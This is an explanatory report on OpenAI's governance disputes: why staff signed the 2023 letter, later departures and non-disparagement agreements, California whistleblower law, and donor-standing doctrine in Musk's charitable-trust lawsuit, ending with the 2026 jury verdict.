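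The staff got only part of what they had asked for. D'Angelo kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board at first. Bret Taylor, one of two people the letter had suggested as directors, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Nadella acknowledged messages in which he had approved some proposed directors and vetoed others. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's inquiry found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

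After OpenAI's staff helped to bring down the old board, Sutskever lost his seat, and the new board had no founding researchers or employee representatives. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

### Why did almost everyone sign?

Some employees surely signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, and people have read it as proof of the staff's loyalty. But three of the signatories whose reasons are best known had serious doubts about him or about the company's direction.

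Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She still wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever, who had wanted him dismissed, publicly said that he "deeply regrets" his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, 2023). He explained at the trial that he had feared the instability would destroy the company, and said, "It was a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

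According to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms, Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. Her reason was nearly the opposite of an endorsement of Altman.

The directors and the executives disagreed about the mission too. When executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and that this would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with it. Her reply is unlikely to have reassured employees who were about to lose their jobs, but she had a point about the charity's purpose. OpenAI existed to benefit humanity, and closing a company could conceivably do that. Sutskever agreed that such circumstances were conceivable but said that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

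Money is the hardest motive to measure. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, giving many employees a chance to turn their shares into cash. Altman's removal put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after he returned. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, but his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. Nobody has shown how the other signatories weighed the sale. Most of them may not have known themselves, because an employee who believed in OpenAI's mission and also had a million dollars at stake had no reason to work out which was making her sign.

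Pressure from colleagues must also have mattered. In 2024 Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Even without any threats, signing became the safe choice once most people had done it. Nobody would want to be one of the few who had not signed if Altman came back, and the signatories had jobs waiting at Microsoft if he did not. They had said only that they might resign, so signing committed them to very little.

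Fear of collapse is the best-supported explanation for why employees signed, because people who disagreed about almost everything else gave it under oath. Each new signature also made collapse more likely, which gave the next person a better reason to sign. The 97 per cent who signed is therefore a poor measure of how many employees approved of Altman. The witnesses had interests of their own, though. Murati had changed sides in public and had to account for it, Campbell testified for Musk, and Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his legal fees. They were also only three people out of more than 750, and two of them were executives.

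### Did leaving change OpenAI?

The November threat to leave worked partly because nobody had to carry it out. Many people have left OpenAI, and their effect on the organisation is less clear.

The most important departures came around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned in December, and in 2021 he and six other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic. He had first tried to change OpenAI from the inside. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman neither accepted nor rejected those conditions. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused them outright.

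The departure of Anthropic's founders did not slow OpenAI's commercial plans, and Microsoft invested again in March 2021. Open Philanthropy also lost its director on OpenAI's board, Karnofsky, because of the departures. In the short run, then, people worried about safety had less influence inside OpenAI than before.

Over a longer period, Anthropic affected OpenAI from outside by competing for the same researchers and customers and by giving safety-minded employees another place to work. Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after Altman's dismissal in November 2023, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea, while the other directors were more open to it and Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles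 that Sutskever could not name.

Anthropic's example also helped OpenAI's management, which cited Anthropic and xAI in defence of its own plan to become a public benefit corporation. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, and an OpenAI co-founder had started xAI. These founders had shown that an AI company could be a public benefit corporation and still be taken seriously on safety, although Anthropic added protections of its own.

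The 2024 departures were more scattered. In 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, called this "the most important work for the long term". Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterwards.

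Campbell's team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to prepare for them, lasted until late 2024. OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the same work. She testified that about half of the team left, and said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work.

Murati resigned in September 2024 along with two other senior executives. By then nine of OpenAI's eleven founders had left or were on extended leave, according to Feldman and colleagues, who take the departures as evidence that OpenAI could not reconcile its public purpose with the pursuit of profit. That explanation fits Leike and Campbell well, but not everyone who left, so counting resignations overstates the protest. Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and Murati said that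 her concerns about Altman were "completely management related".

The departures did not seem to deter investors. About a week after Murati resigned, OpenAI completed a funding round that valued it at $157 billion. The terms reportedly let investors convert their money into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. This condition pushed OpenAI further in a commercial direction while people with doubts about that direction were leaving.

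Leike's departure may have had some effect because he explained it publicly. Eleven days after his statement, OpenAI's board created a safety and security committee, though OpenAI may already have been planning it. Altman sat on the committee until September, which limited its independence. Employees lose their influence within a company when they leave, but they can at least embarrass it into responding if they explain why they left. For years, OpenAI's contracts had discouraged departing employees from doing so.

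### Shares in exchange for silence

On 17 May 2024, three days after Leike and Sutskever announced their departures, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and forbade them to mention that promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stakes they had already earned by working there.

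For long-serving employees, this could be most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign, believing he was giving up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI could also apply pressure less drastically, by excluding former employees from the share sales it organised. Its shares did not trade on any market, so these sales were normally the only way former employees could turn their shares into cash.

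Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading that part, but his critics among the former staff did not believe him.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that matters less than Altman suggested. Employees deciding whether to sign could not know that it never would, and those who signed kept quiet, so OpenAI had no need to punish them. The arrangement was also hard to detect, because outsiders could not tell whether former employees had no criticisms or had promised not to make any.

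Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones, and said it would remove these terms from its exit paperwork. This is probably the clearest case of former staff changing OpenAI's conduct. They did it without a vote or a lawsuit, through one person's refusal to sign and a few leaked documents.

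In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to end agreements that punish criticism of a company over risk, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and that much of what worried them was legal.

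### What former employees told the court and the regulators

On 11 April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Campbell and Kokotajlo, asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's lawsuit. Such a brief lets people who are not parties to a case give the judge information or arguments. The twelve opposed OpenAI's plan to separate the company from the nonprofit. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them.

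Their most useful evidence was about recruiting. They said that OpenAI staff commonly told candidates that the nonprofit's control distinguished OpenAI from competitors such as Google and Anthropic and was an important reason to join. OpenAI used the same argument with employees who were considering leaving for those competitors, including some of the twelve. They also said that Altman told a staff meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "paramount" in keeping safety and public benefit ahead of short-term gains. If they are right about the date, he said this more than a year after OpenAI had moved its staff to the for-profit side.

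One of the twelve also called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. The account of recruiting is stronger than this one former employee's judgement, because several people who had worked in different parts of OpenAI supported it and it fits what OpenAI was saying publicly. It shows that the structure helped OpenAI hire and keep people, but not that OpenAI put any such assurance into their contracts. A recruiter's description of how a company is governed does not normally stop the board from changing it.

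The former employees had no claims of their own before the court, so their brief could not win them anything, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not have to decide what OpenAI owed them. On 1 May she dismissed some of Musk's claims and allowed others, including fraud, to continue. A year later a jury rejected the remaining claims because Musk had brought them too late, without deciding what OpenAI's early assurances meant.

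Later in April 2025, former employees joined academics and nonprofit leaders in signing "Not For Private Gain", an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the planned restructuring and keep the charity in control. The attorneys general were a better audience because they could negotiate with OpenAI directly, without waiting for a trial. On 5 May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control. The former employees had helped make the public case, but several other groups did too, and the attorneys general may well have reached the same view without the former employees' help.

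### What whistleblower law protects

California has since given some AI employees a specific right to report dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to companies that train the largest AI models.

The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion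 of damage, in a single incident.

A company may not punish an employee for such a report, or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

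SB 53 would have helped with some of the complaints about OpenAI but not others. The act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a safety researcher who found that managers had skipped a review promised in the framework could report a breach of the law. The act would not cover a finance employee who thought the charity was giving up its assets too cheaply, because the job is not about safety and the loss is not a catastrophic risk. That employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who tell a public agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

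Neither law gives employees a general right to tell a newspaper that their company is abandoning its mission. Leike's public statement would not have counted as a protected report under SB 53. Federal securities rules also prohibit companies from stopping people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had done that. This protection will matter more if OpenAI lists its shares, because the company will then have to disclose much more to investors.

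### From one company to the whole industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones.

The signatories of the 2023 letter all worked for one company and could win by threatening to leave it. In 2026 the problem was competition among several companies, and leaving any one of them would not have solved it. An employee who resigns in protest may only help the developer's rivals, as OpenAI's staff had seen when Anthropic's founders left. Employees who appealed to the government together could ask for limits on their own employer without asking it to fall behind its rivals.

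The 1,100 signatories also did not threaten to quit, which had been the strongest part of the OpenAI staff's letter in 2023. Almost everyone at OpenAI signed that letter, while the 1,100 came from companies that together employ many thousands of people. Their letter shows that concern about the speed of AI development extends well beyond a few people who have already resigned. But the government can ignore it without losing any researchers, which OpenAI's board could not do in 2023.

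## When does a gift bind a charity, and who can enforce it?

By 2020 OpenAI's early donors had little practical power left, so they could demand only what the law entitled them to. A charity must use its money for its stated purposes. It must also follow a donor's wishes if the donor attached them to the gift in a way the law recognises, but most donors don't. Even a donor who did may lack standing, the legal right to bring a claim, because courts have traditionally left it to the state to police charities.

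### Five kinds of arrangement

Most donations are unrestricted gifts, which a charity can spend on anything within its purposes. A charity may use a restricted gift only for a purpose the donor specified, such as scholarships for nurses. Some donors also keep a right of return, so that the charity loses the money if it breaks a stated condition. A donor and a charity can exchange promises in a contract, such as a grant in return for regular reports. A gift can also create a charitable trust, in which the recipient holds property for a charitable purpose and can be sued for departing from it.

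These arrangements overlap, since a restricted gift often creates a trust and a contract may include a right of return. The label matters mostly after a charity has broken the gift's terms, because a trust lets it keep the money but use it only as intended, while a right of return makes it forfeit the money. California courts prefer to read a gift as a trust, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), so a donor who wants forfeiture must say so expressly in the document.

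In California, "charitable trust" also has a wider meaning. OpenAI itself cited a 1953 case, *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, in which the state's supreme court treated everything a purely charitable corporation owns as held in trust for the purposes in its articles. In this wider sense, even an unrestricted gift has some protection, but its donor has no better claim than anyone else. Musk needed the narrower kind of trust, one created by his own gifts.

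Judge Gonzalez Rogers set out the three elements of a charitable trust in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026. The settlor, the person who creates the trust, must show an intention to create it, the trust must contain property, and its purpose must be charitable. Musk's cash was property, and AI research for the public's benefit is a charitable purpose, as are education and many other activities that help the community. OpenAI argued that his time, expertise and reputation did not count as property, since nobody can hold another person's labour in trust. The hard question was whether Musk had given his money for a particular purpose or had simply given it to OpenAI.

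Under section 28 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a gift to a charity for its "general purposes" creates no trust, but a gift to the same charity for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. The Restatement is a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. It is not itself law, but courts often follow it.

### What terms did Musk attach?

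Musk testified that his gifts had two fundamental terms, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would be open source. OpenAI replied that these were only its own public commitments, which Musk had taken from its certificate of incorporation and charter. Every donor expects a charity to follow its founding documents, so if that expectation were enough to create a trust, hardly any gift would be general.

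OpenAI also pointed to its tax filings and audited accounts, which reported no donations with restrictions more specific than its stated purposes. Musk had access to these and never objected. OpenAI's bylaws gave it complete discretion over contributions, which also suggests that the donations carried no narrower restrictions.

Musk's two terms, that OpenAI publish everything and that it stay a nonprofit, are hard to prove for different reasons. A firm duty to publish everything would have gone well beyond the loosely worded 2015 certificate, so it could easily count as a specific purpose, but Musk would have needed evidence that OpenAI had accepted it. Staying a nonprofit was much closer to what OpenAI had already announced, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI agreed to it but harder to show that it was a special term of Musk's gifts.

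### Why the judge called it a toss-up

Judge Gonzalez Rogers first considered the question in March 2025. Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI from taking steps towards becoming a for-profit until a trial. To get one, he had to show, among other things, that he was likely to win.

Nobody had drawn up a gift agreement, and Musk's evidence was mostly emails. In June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In March 2016 Musk replied "Sounds good" to Brockman's description of OpenAI's altruistic aims. The most specific exchange was in September 2017, when Musk demanded a commitment to the nonprofit and Altman reassured him.

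The dates weaken this evidence. As OpenAI later argued, Musk had already given most of the money by September 2017, so that exchange could hardly have set the terms of his earlier gifts. At most, it could apply to the rent he paid afterwards. The emails from 2015 and 2016 are early enough, but in them people agree about what kind of organisation they wanted without discussing what would happen to Musk's money if the organisation changed.

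The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but not sufficient for an injunction, partly because OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making the organisation a for-profit. She called his chances of success a "toss-up". If there was a trust, she wrote, stopping a breach would be in the public interest and the balance of fairness would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs". She refused the injunction and offered an early trial instead.

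Commentators disagreed about what the ruling meant. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, thought the judge meant that there might well be a trust but she needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in his Obsolete Newsletter that only Musk's standing kept him from getting the injunction. Grundfest's reading is better, because the judge found in a footnote that Musk's standing was sufficient for the purposes of the motion, but she could not yet tell whether his gifts had created a trust.

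Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School said that without "a binding legal contract" a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert (quoted in Meyer 2025, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*). This is a sound practical warning to donors, but it overstates the law, because a trust can exist without a contract. Musk's difficulty was that he lacked a signed document, which would also have been the best evidence of a trust.

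### Why the question went to trial

In the motion that led to the January 2026 order, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant this only if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter, and must read the evidence in the other side's favour. Musk therefore had to show only that there was something for a trial to decide, a much easier task than in March 2025, when he had to show that he would probably win.

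Judge Gonzalez Rogers also rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor's terms must add something to the charity's mission. She pointed out that a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust, although research is already part of the hospital's work. She thought the same was true of a condition that a nonprofit, open-source organisation should remain one. She left for trial the disputed factual question of whether Musk had attached that condition. His lawyers had also argued that the general-purposes rule applies to ordinary donors but not to founders. She called that argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not decide it.

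The hospital comparison only partly works. A research hospital also treats patients and maintains its buildings, so limiting a gift to research rules out many things that the hospital could otherwise buy. A condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit limits what sort of organisation OpenAI can become, perhaps long after the gift is spent, but does not restrict what OpenAI may spend it on. If donors can create a trust just by repeating a charity's mission, the general-purposes rule has little effect.

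A donor can insist on something that is also in the founding documents, and Musk may have done so. He admitted at trial that he had not had anyone set terms for his gifts, which did not help his case. The jury found that he had sued too late, so there is still no ruling on whether his gifts created a trust.

### The state's monopoly on enforcement

A private trust has named beneficiaries, who will usually complain if the trustee misuses their money. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or in OpenAI's case all of humanity, and no particular person can speak for them. The common law therefore made the attorney general responsible for enforcing a charity's obligations. Donors traditionally could not enforce them, because they had given up their interest in the money when they donated it.

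California relaxed the attorney general's exclusive power to sue in a case brought by a charity's trustees. In 1961 most of the 26 trustees of a college of osteopathy, then a separate branch of medicine with its own training, decided to turn it into a conventional medical school. Three trustees sued the rest. The attorney general had reviewed the plan, concluded that it would not harm the public interest, and argued that nobody else could sue. Traynor (1964) held for the majority of the state's supreme court in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* that the three trustees could sue. He pointed out that an attorney general with many other duties may not notice misconduct or have time to pursue it. Justice McComb dissented because he thought the legislature had given the power to sue to the attorney general alone.

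Traynor also held that the attorney general had asked the wrong question, because a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, even if a different use would also be good for the public. OpenAI can argue that a foundation with a stake worth $130 billion will do more good than a small laboratory that publishes its code. Under *Holt*, that argument would not settle whether OpenAI could use assets given for one purpose to pursue another.

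Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told The Obsolete Newsletter that a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct. His example was the March of Dimes, which moved on to other work after polio was nearly eliminated in the United States. OpenAI's original purpose isn't defunct, but the company would answer that it is still pursuing that purpose by commercial means.

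### How donors got a way in

*Holt* was about trustees, so Traynor did not have to decide whether donors could sue, and both sides in Musk's case quoted his opinion. He wrote that donors who direct their gifts to certain purposes have an interest in how the charity uses them. But he also repeated an older rule that only a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a right to get the property back can object to the use of trust property, and Musk was none of these.

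The L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA's medical school, then sued because it said UCLA had not appointed anyone who met the gift's conditions. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005), the appeal court decided that the agreement was a contract with a condition rather than a charitable trust, and that the donor could sue, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Standing to Sue to Enforce Terms of Donation*. The court added that even if the gift had created a trust, the attorney general's powers would not have prevented this donor from suing to enforce it.

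Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on that additional point. OpenAI argued that the point applied only to donors who had kept a right to have their gift returned, as OpenAI claimed L.B. Research had. The judge replied that under L.B. Research's agreement the money would have gone to another University of California medical school, not back to the donor. She was right about the agreement, but L.B. Research, unlike Musk, had a written document that set conditions and a consequence for breaking them.

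Section 94 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, published in 2012, allows a settlor to sue to enforce a charitable trust. The Second Restatement, of 1959, had expressly ruled this out. The institute reasoned that society should honour donors' reasonable expectations and that charitable trusts need better enforcement.

### Did Musk have standing?

Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had standing to enforce the trust. She reasoned that California's supreme court had adopted the Second Restatement in *Holt* and that later California courts had treated the Third as its update, so the Third's new rule on settlors applied. She also found that Musk had a "special interest" in the trust, the test used in *Holt*, because he had kept a right to advise on where his money went and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to it.

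OpenAI had objected that no California court had endorsed this change. The Third Restatement's commentary describes it as a departure from tradition. OpenAI also cited a California appeal court's statement in 2007, two years after *L.B. Research*, that a settlor who keeps no right of return "lacks standing". Federal judges in Los Angeles took a similar view in 2016 and 2025.

The judge wrote that OpenAI's argument "collapses upon a quick review" of the cases, but the question seems less clear-cut than that. Although she may well be right about where the law is going, her ruling is a federal trial judge's reading of state law, and California's courts do not have to follow it.

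She also found that Musk qualified under a statute, section 5142 of California's Corporations Code. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5142* reproduces the list of people who may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

| Who may sue | How this applied to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The corporation, or a member suing in its name | The members were the directors, and Musk had stopped being one in 2018 |
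| An officer | Musk was not an officer |
| A director | Musk had left the board six years before he sued |
| Someone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets | Musk relied on this category |
| The attorney general, or a person the attorney general authorises | California's attorney general refused to authorise Musk |

Musk had told the court that he kept no right of return, and in October 2025 he dropped his last contract claim. The judge placed him in the fourth category because of his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". This seems to be the weakest part of her reasoning on standing. The list requires a contractual interest, and a quasi-contract fits awkwardly because it is an obligation that a court imposes for fairness when the parties have no real contract.

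OpenAI also argued that section 5142 covers only corporations formed in California, and said no court had applied it to one formed elsewhere. States normally leave a corporation's internal affairs to the state where it was formed, which for OpenAI is Delaware. The judge answered that OpenAI had its headquarters, had built up its charitable assets, and had allegedly breached its duties in California.

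Even if a claim under section 5142 succeeds, a court cannot cancel a contract that breaches the trust when another party has paid money under it in good faith without actually knowing of the donor's restriction, according to FindLaw. This protection for investors makes an informal understanding between founders especially easy to defeat, because an investor who checks the charity's documents will not find it there.

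A director's standing depends on when they sue. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI's directors had approved deals in which they had a financial interest, because Musk and Zilis were only former board members. But a director who sues while still on the board can continue the case after losing the seat, under the 2023 decision in *Turner v. Victoria*, as summarised by Justia. If Musk had sued before resigning in 2018, he could have established standing much more easily, though OpenAI had not yet done most of what he later complained about.

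### Gifts that went through an intermediary

Musk gave his $38 million through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. OpenAI argued that this alone defeated his claim. It said the intermediaries owned the money when they passed it on, so they were the donors and, if there was a trust, its settlors. Musk could not impose conditions on money that was no longer his, OpenAI argued, and there was no evidence that Vanguard, Fidelity or YC.org had imposed any. It added that he had taken a tax deduction available only because he had given up control.

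OpenAI's main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022). Philip Pinkert had a donor-advised fund at Schwab and sued because he thought Schwab's fees were too high. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, held that he lacked standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which requires anyone suing in federal court to have suffered a real injury of their own. Schwab had not interfered with his right to advise on which charities received the money, and he had no right to advise on the money used to pay its fees.

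Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI had read *Pinkert* too broadly. Pinkert had sued the fund over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that finally received the money. Musk was also relying on his right to advise on donations, which he had kept and used. The trial court in *Pinkert* had noted that Pinkert never claimed his gift was restricted. The judge added that the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts with much less enforcement.

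That last concern is serious because many wealthy people now give through donor-advised funds. Her other reasons distinguish *Pinkert* fairly well but do not fully answer OpenAI's point about who the settlor was. A person who has irrevocably given money to Fidelity can recommend that Fidelity send it to OpenAI, but it is less clear how that recommendation can carry binding terms if Fidelity never mentions them. OpenAI said that no court had let a donor in this position sue the final recipient, and the judge did not name one that had.

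### Connecticut, New York and Delaware

Other states also disagree about whether donors can enforce restrictions on their gifts. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions* describes a "considerable, but by no means consistent" loosening of the old rule against donor enforcement.

Connecticut took the strict view in *Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The foundation had paid for scholarships in medical fields, which the university gave to nursing students until it closed its nursing school. The foundation said the university had then mixed the money with its general funds. Connecticut's supreme court held that the foundation could not sue even if this was true, because it had not reserved that right when it made the gift.

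A New York appeal court was more generous to donors in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers had promised the hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment centre, and after his death the hospital decided to sell the centre's building. The attorney general reached a settlement with the hospital, but Smithers's widow thought it inadequate. The court let her sue on behalf of his estate, reasoning that a donor is often better placed than the attorney general to watch over a gift.

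Musk's facts were weaker than those in either case, because Smithers and the Herzog Foundation had each clearly given money for a specific programme.

Delaware law would probably have been worse for Musk than California law. OpenAI cited *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which Delaware's supreme court described a founder's contribution to a charitable corporation as an outright gift for its corporate purposes, subject to its certificate and bylaws. Under that approach, a court would look for a donor's protection in documents the board can usually amend. Delaware's attorney general can still enforce them, and she told the court in Musk's case that she would examine any restructuring.

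### Where employees stand

Employees have even less standing than donors. Section 5142's list does not include them unless they are also officers or directors of the charity, and most of OpenAI's staff have worked for its for-profit side since 2019. A researcher who took lower pay because she believed in the mission has arguably given OpenAI more than many donors did, but her contribution creates no trust if labour cannot be trust property. She might have a claim for breach of contract or fraud if OpenAI made her a specific promise, and she would have the same standing as a donor if she also gave money.

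Founders on the board are an exception. If Judge Gonzalez Rogers is right that section 5142 applies to OpenAI, Sutskever could have sued as a director until he lost his seat in November 2023. Other employees can send evidence to the attorney general, ask for authorisation to sue in the state's name, or file a friend-of-the-court brief, as the twelve former employees tried to do in 2025, but each of these depends on someone else deciding to act.

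### Should donors be able to sue?

The best argument for donor suits is that attorneys general cannot enforce the terms of gifts alone. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article on California, argues that the attorney general has too many duties and too little money to make charitable gifts a priority. Dorff made a similar point about OpenAI. He said that attorneys general plainly have standing, but that it would be unusual for one to use it. A large donor, by contrast, knows what the charity promised, is likely to notice if it breaks the promise, and can afford lawyers.

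*A Charitable Catch-22* also sets out the main objection, that charities could face harassing lawsuits from any minor donor. Kenneth Karst, whose 1960 article in the *Harvard Law Review* influenced *Holt*, answered this objection for suits by trustees, who are few and already have a duty to look after the charity. His answer doesn't work for donors. A popular charity may have thousands of them, they may want incompatible things, and their judgement about what the charity should do can decline over time.

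Legal scholars writing before the Third Restatement's section 94 found little support for donor suits in existing law. Iris Goodwin wrote in 2005 that nearly all modern American authorities denied donors standing to enforce a restricted gift unless the donors had expressly kept a right of return. Evelyn Brody wrote in 2007 that the new Restatement would treat restricted gifts to charitable corporations as trusts, but not gifts for general purposes. OpenAI cited both, but neither passage shows that donors *should* be denied standing, and Goodwin was describing the law before the American Law Institute changed its rule.

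Musk's lawsuit offers evidence for both sides of the debate over whether donors should be able to sue. It made public Brockman's private notes and Microsoft's internal emails, which no attorney general had released. But Musk also owned a competitor. In February 2025, while asking the court to stop OpenAI from transferring its assets to a for-profit, he led a group that offered $97.4 billion to buy them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers noted that the offer undermined his claim that a transfer would cause irreparable harm. A sensible compromise would be to let donors enforce terms that the charity accepted in writing, with any money recovered staying in charitable use. This would exclude most nuisance suits and very possibly Musk's.

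### Three gifts of $1 million

Suppose three donors each give $1 million directly to a Californian AI charity. The first sets no terms. The second has a signed letter limiting the money to open-source research. The third has a letter saying the money comes back to her if the charity ever moves its research into a for-profit company. Five years later the charity does that, and the new company keeps its models secret.

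| Gift | What binds the charity | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Only the purposes in its founding documents | The attorney general, or a current director or officer, but almost certainly not the donor |
| For open-source research | Its purposes, plus the limit on this $1 million | The same people, and probably the donor in California or New York, but not in Connecticut unless she reserved the right |
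| With a right of return | Its purposes, plus the condition | The donor, who can claim the money under the letter, while the attorney general can still enforce the charity's purposes |

The restriction applies only to the donor's own $1 million, so it may protect less than she expects. If the charity spent that money on open-source research in the first two years, it kept its promise, and she cannot object if it uses other people's money to build a secret model. She has a good case only if some of her money is left or the charity spent it on something else. To control what the organisation becomes, she would have needed a promise about the organisation as a whole.

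The donor with a right of return has the clearest claim, but only for $1 million. She gets no share of the company's increased value, and the payment would be small for a successful company. Her letter may also prevent her from taking a tax deduction, because American tax rules generally deny one unless the chance of the gift being returned is negligible. She could not keep this right if she gave through a donor-advised fund, because the money would no longer be hers to reclaim.

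She could avoid most of these problems by naming another charity to receive the money if the first breaks the agreement, much as L.B. Research did with the other medical schools. A nonprofit that publishes open-source AI would be an obvious choice. It would have its own reason to check whether the first charity kept to the agreement, and could keep checking after she died.

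## What did Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI decide?

The court decided only that Musk had sued too late. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury took less than two hours to reach that conclusion, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Nobody ruled on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had broken the trust's terms. But a lot of evidence on both questions became public through the case.

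### From 26 claims to three

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that suit, filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024, and added Microsoft as a defendant on 14 November. In a court filing shortly before the trial, OpenAI (2026) counted 26 claims that Musk had originally made. This is what happened to the main ones:

| Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
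| Three claims on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit | The judge had dismissed them by May 2025, because Musk had no standing to sue for the nonprofit |
| Nine claims about competition and advertising | The judge left them for a second phase of the case |
| Breach of an implied contract | Musk gave it up in October 2025 in favour of unjust enrichment |
| Interference with a contract, against Microsoft | It depended on the contract claim, as Musk conceded in January 2026 |
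| Unjust enrichment, against Microsoft | The judge rejected it in January 2026, because Musk had given Microsoft nothing |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Musk dropped both in April 2026 |
| Breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Both went to the jury |
| Aiding a breach of charitable trust, against Microsoft | It went to the jury |

Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit, at someone else's expense, that one ought in fairness to give back.

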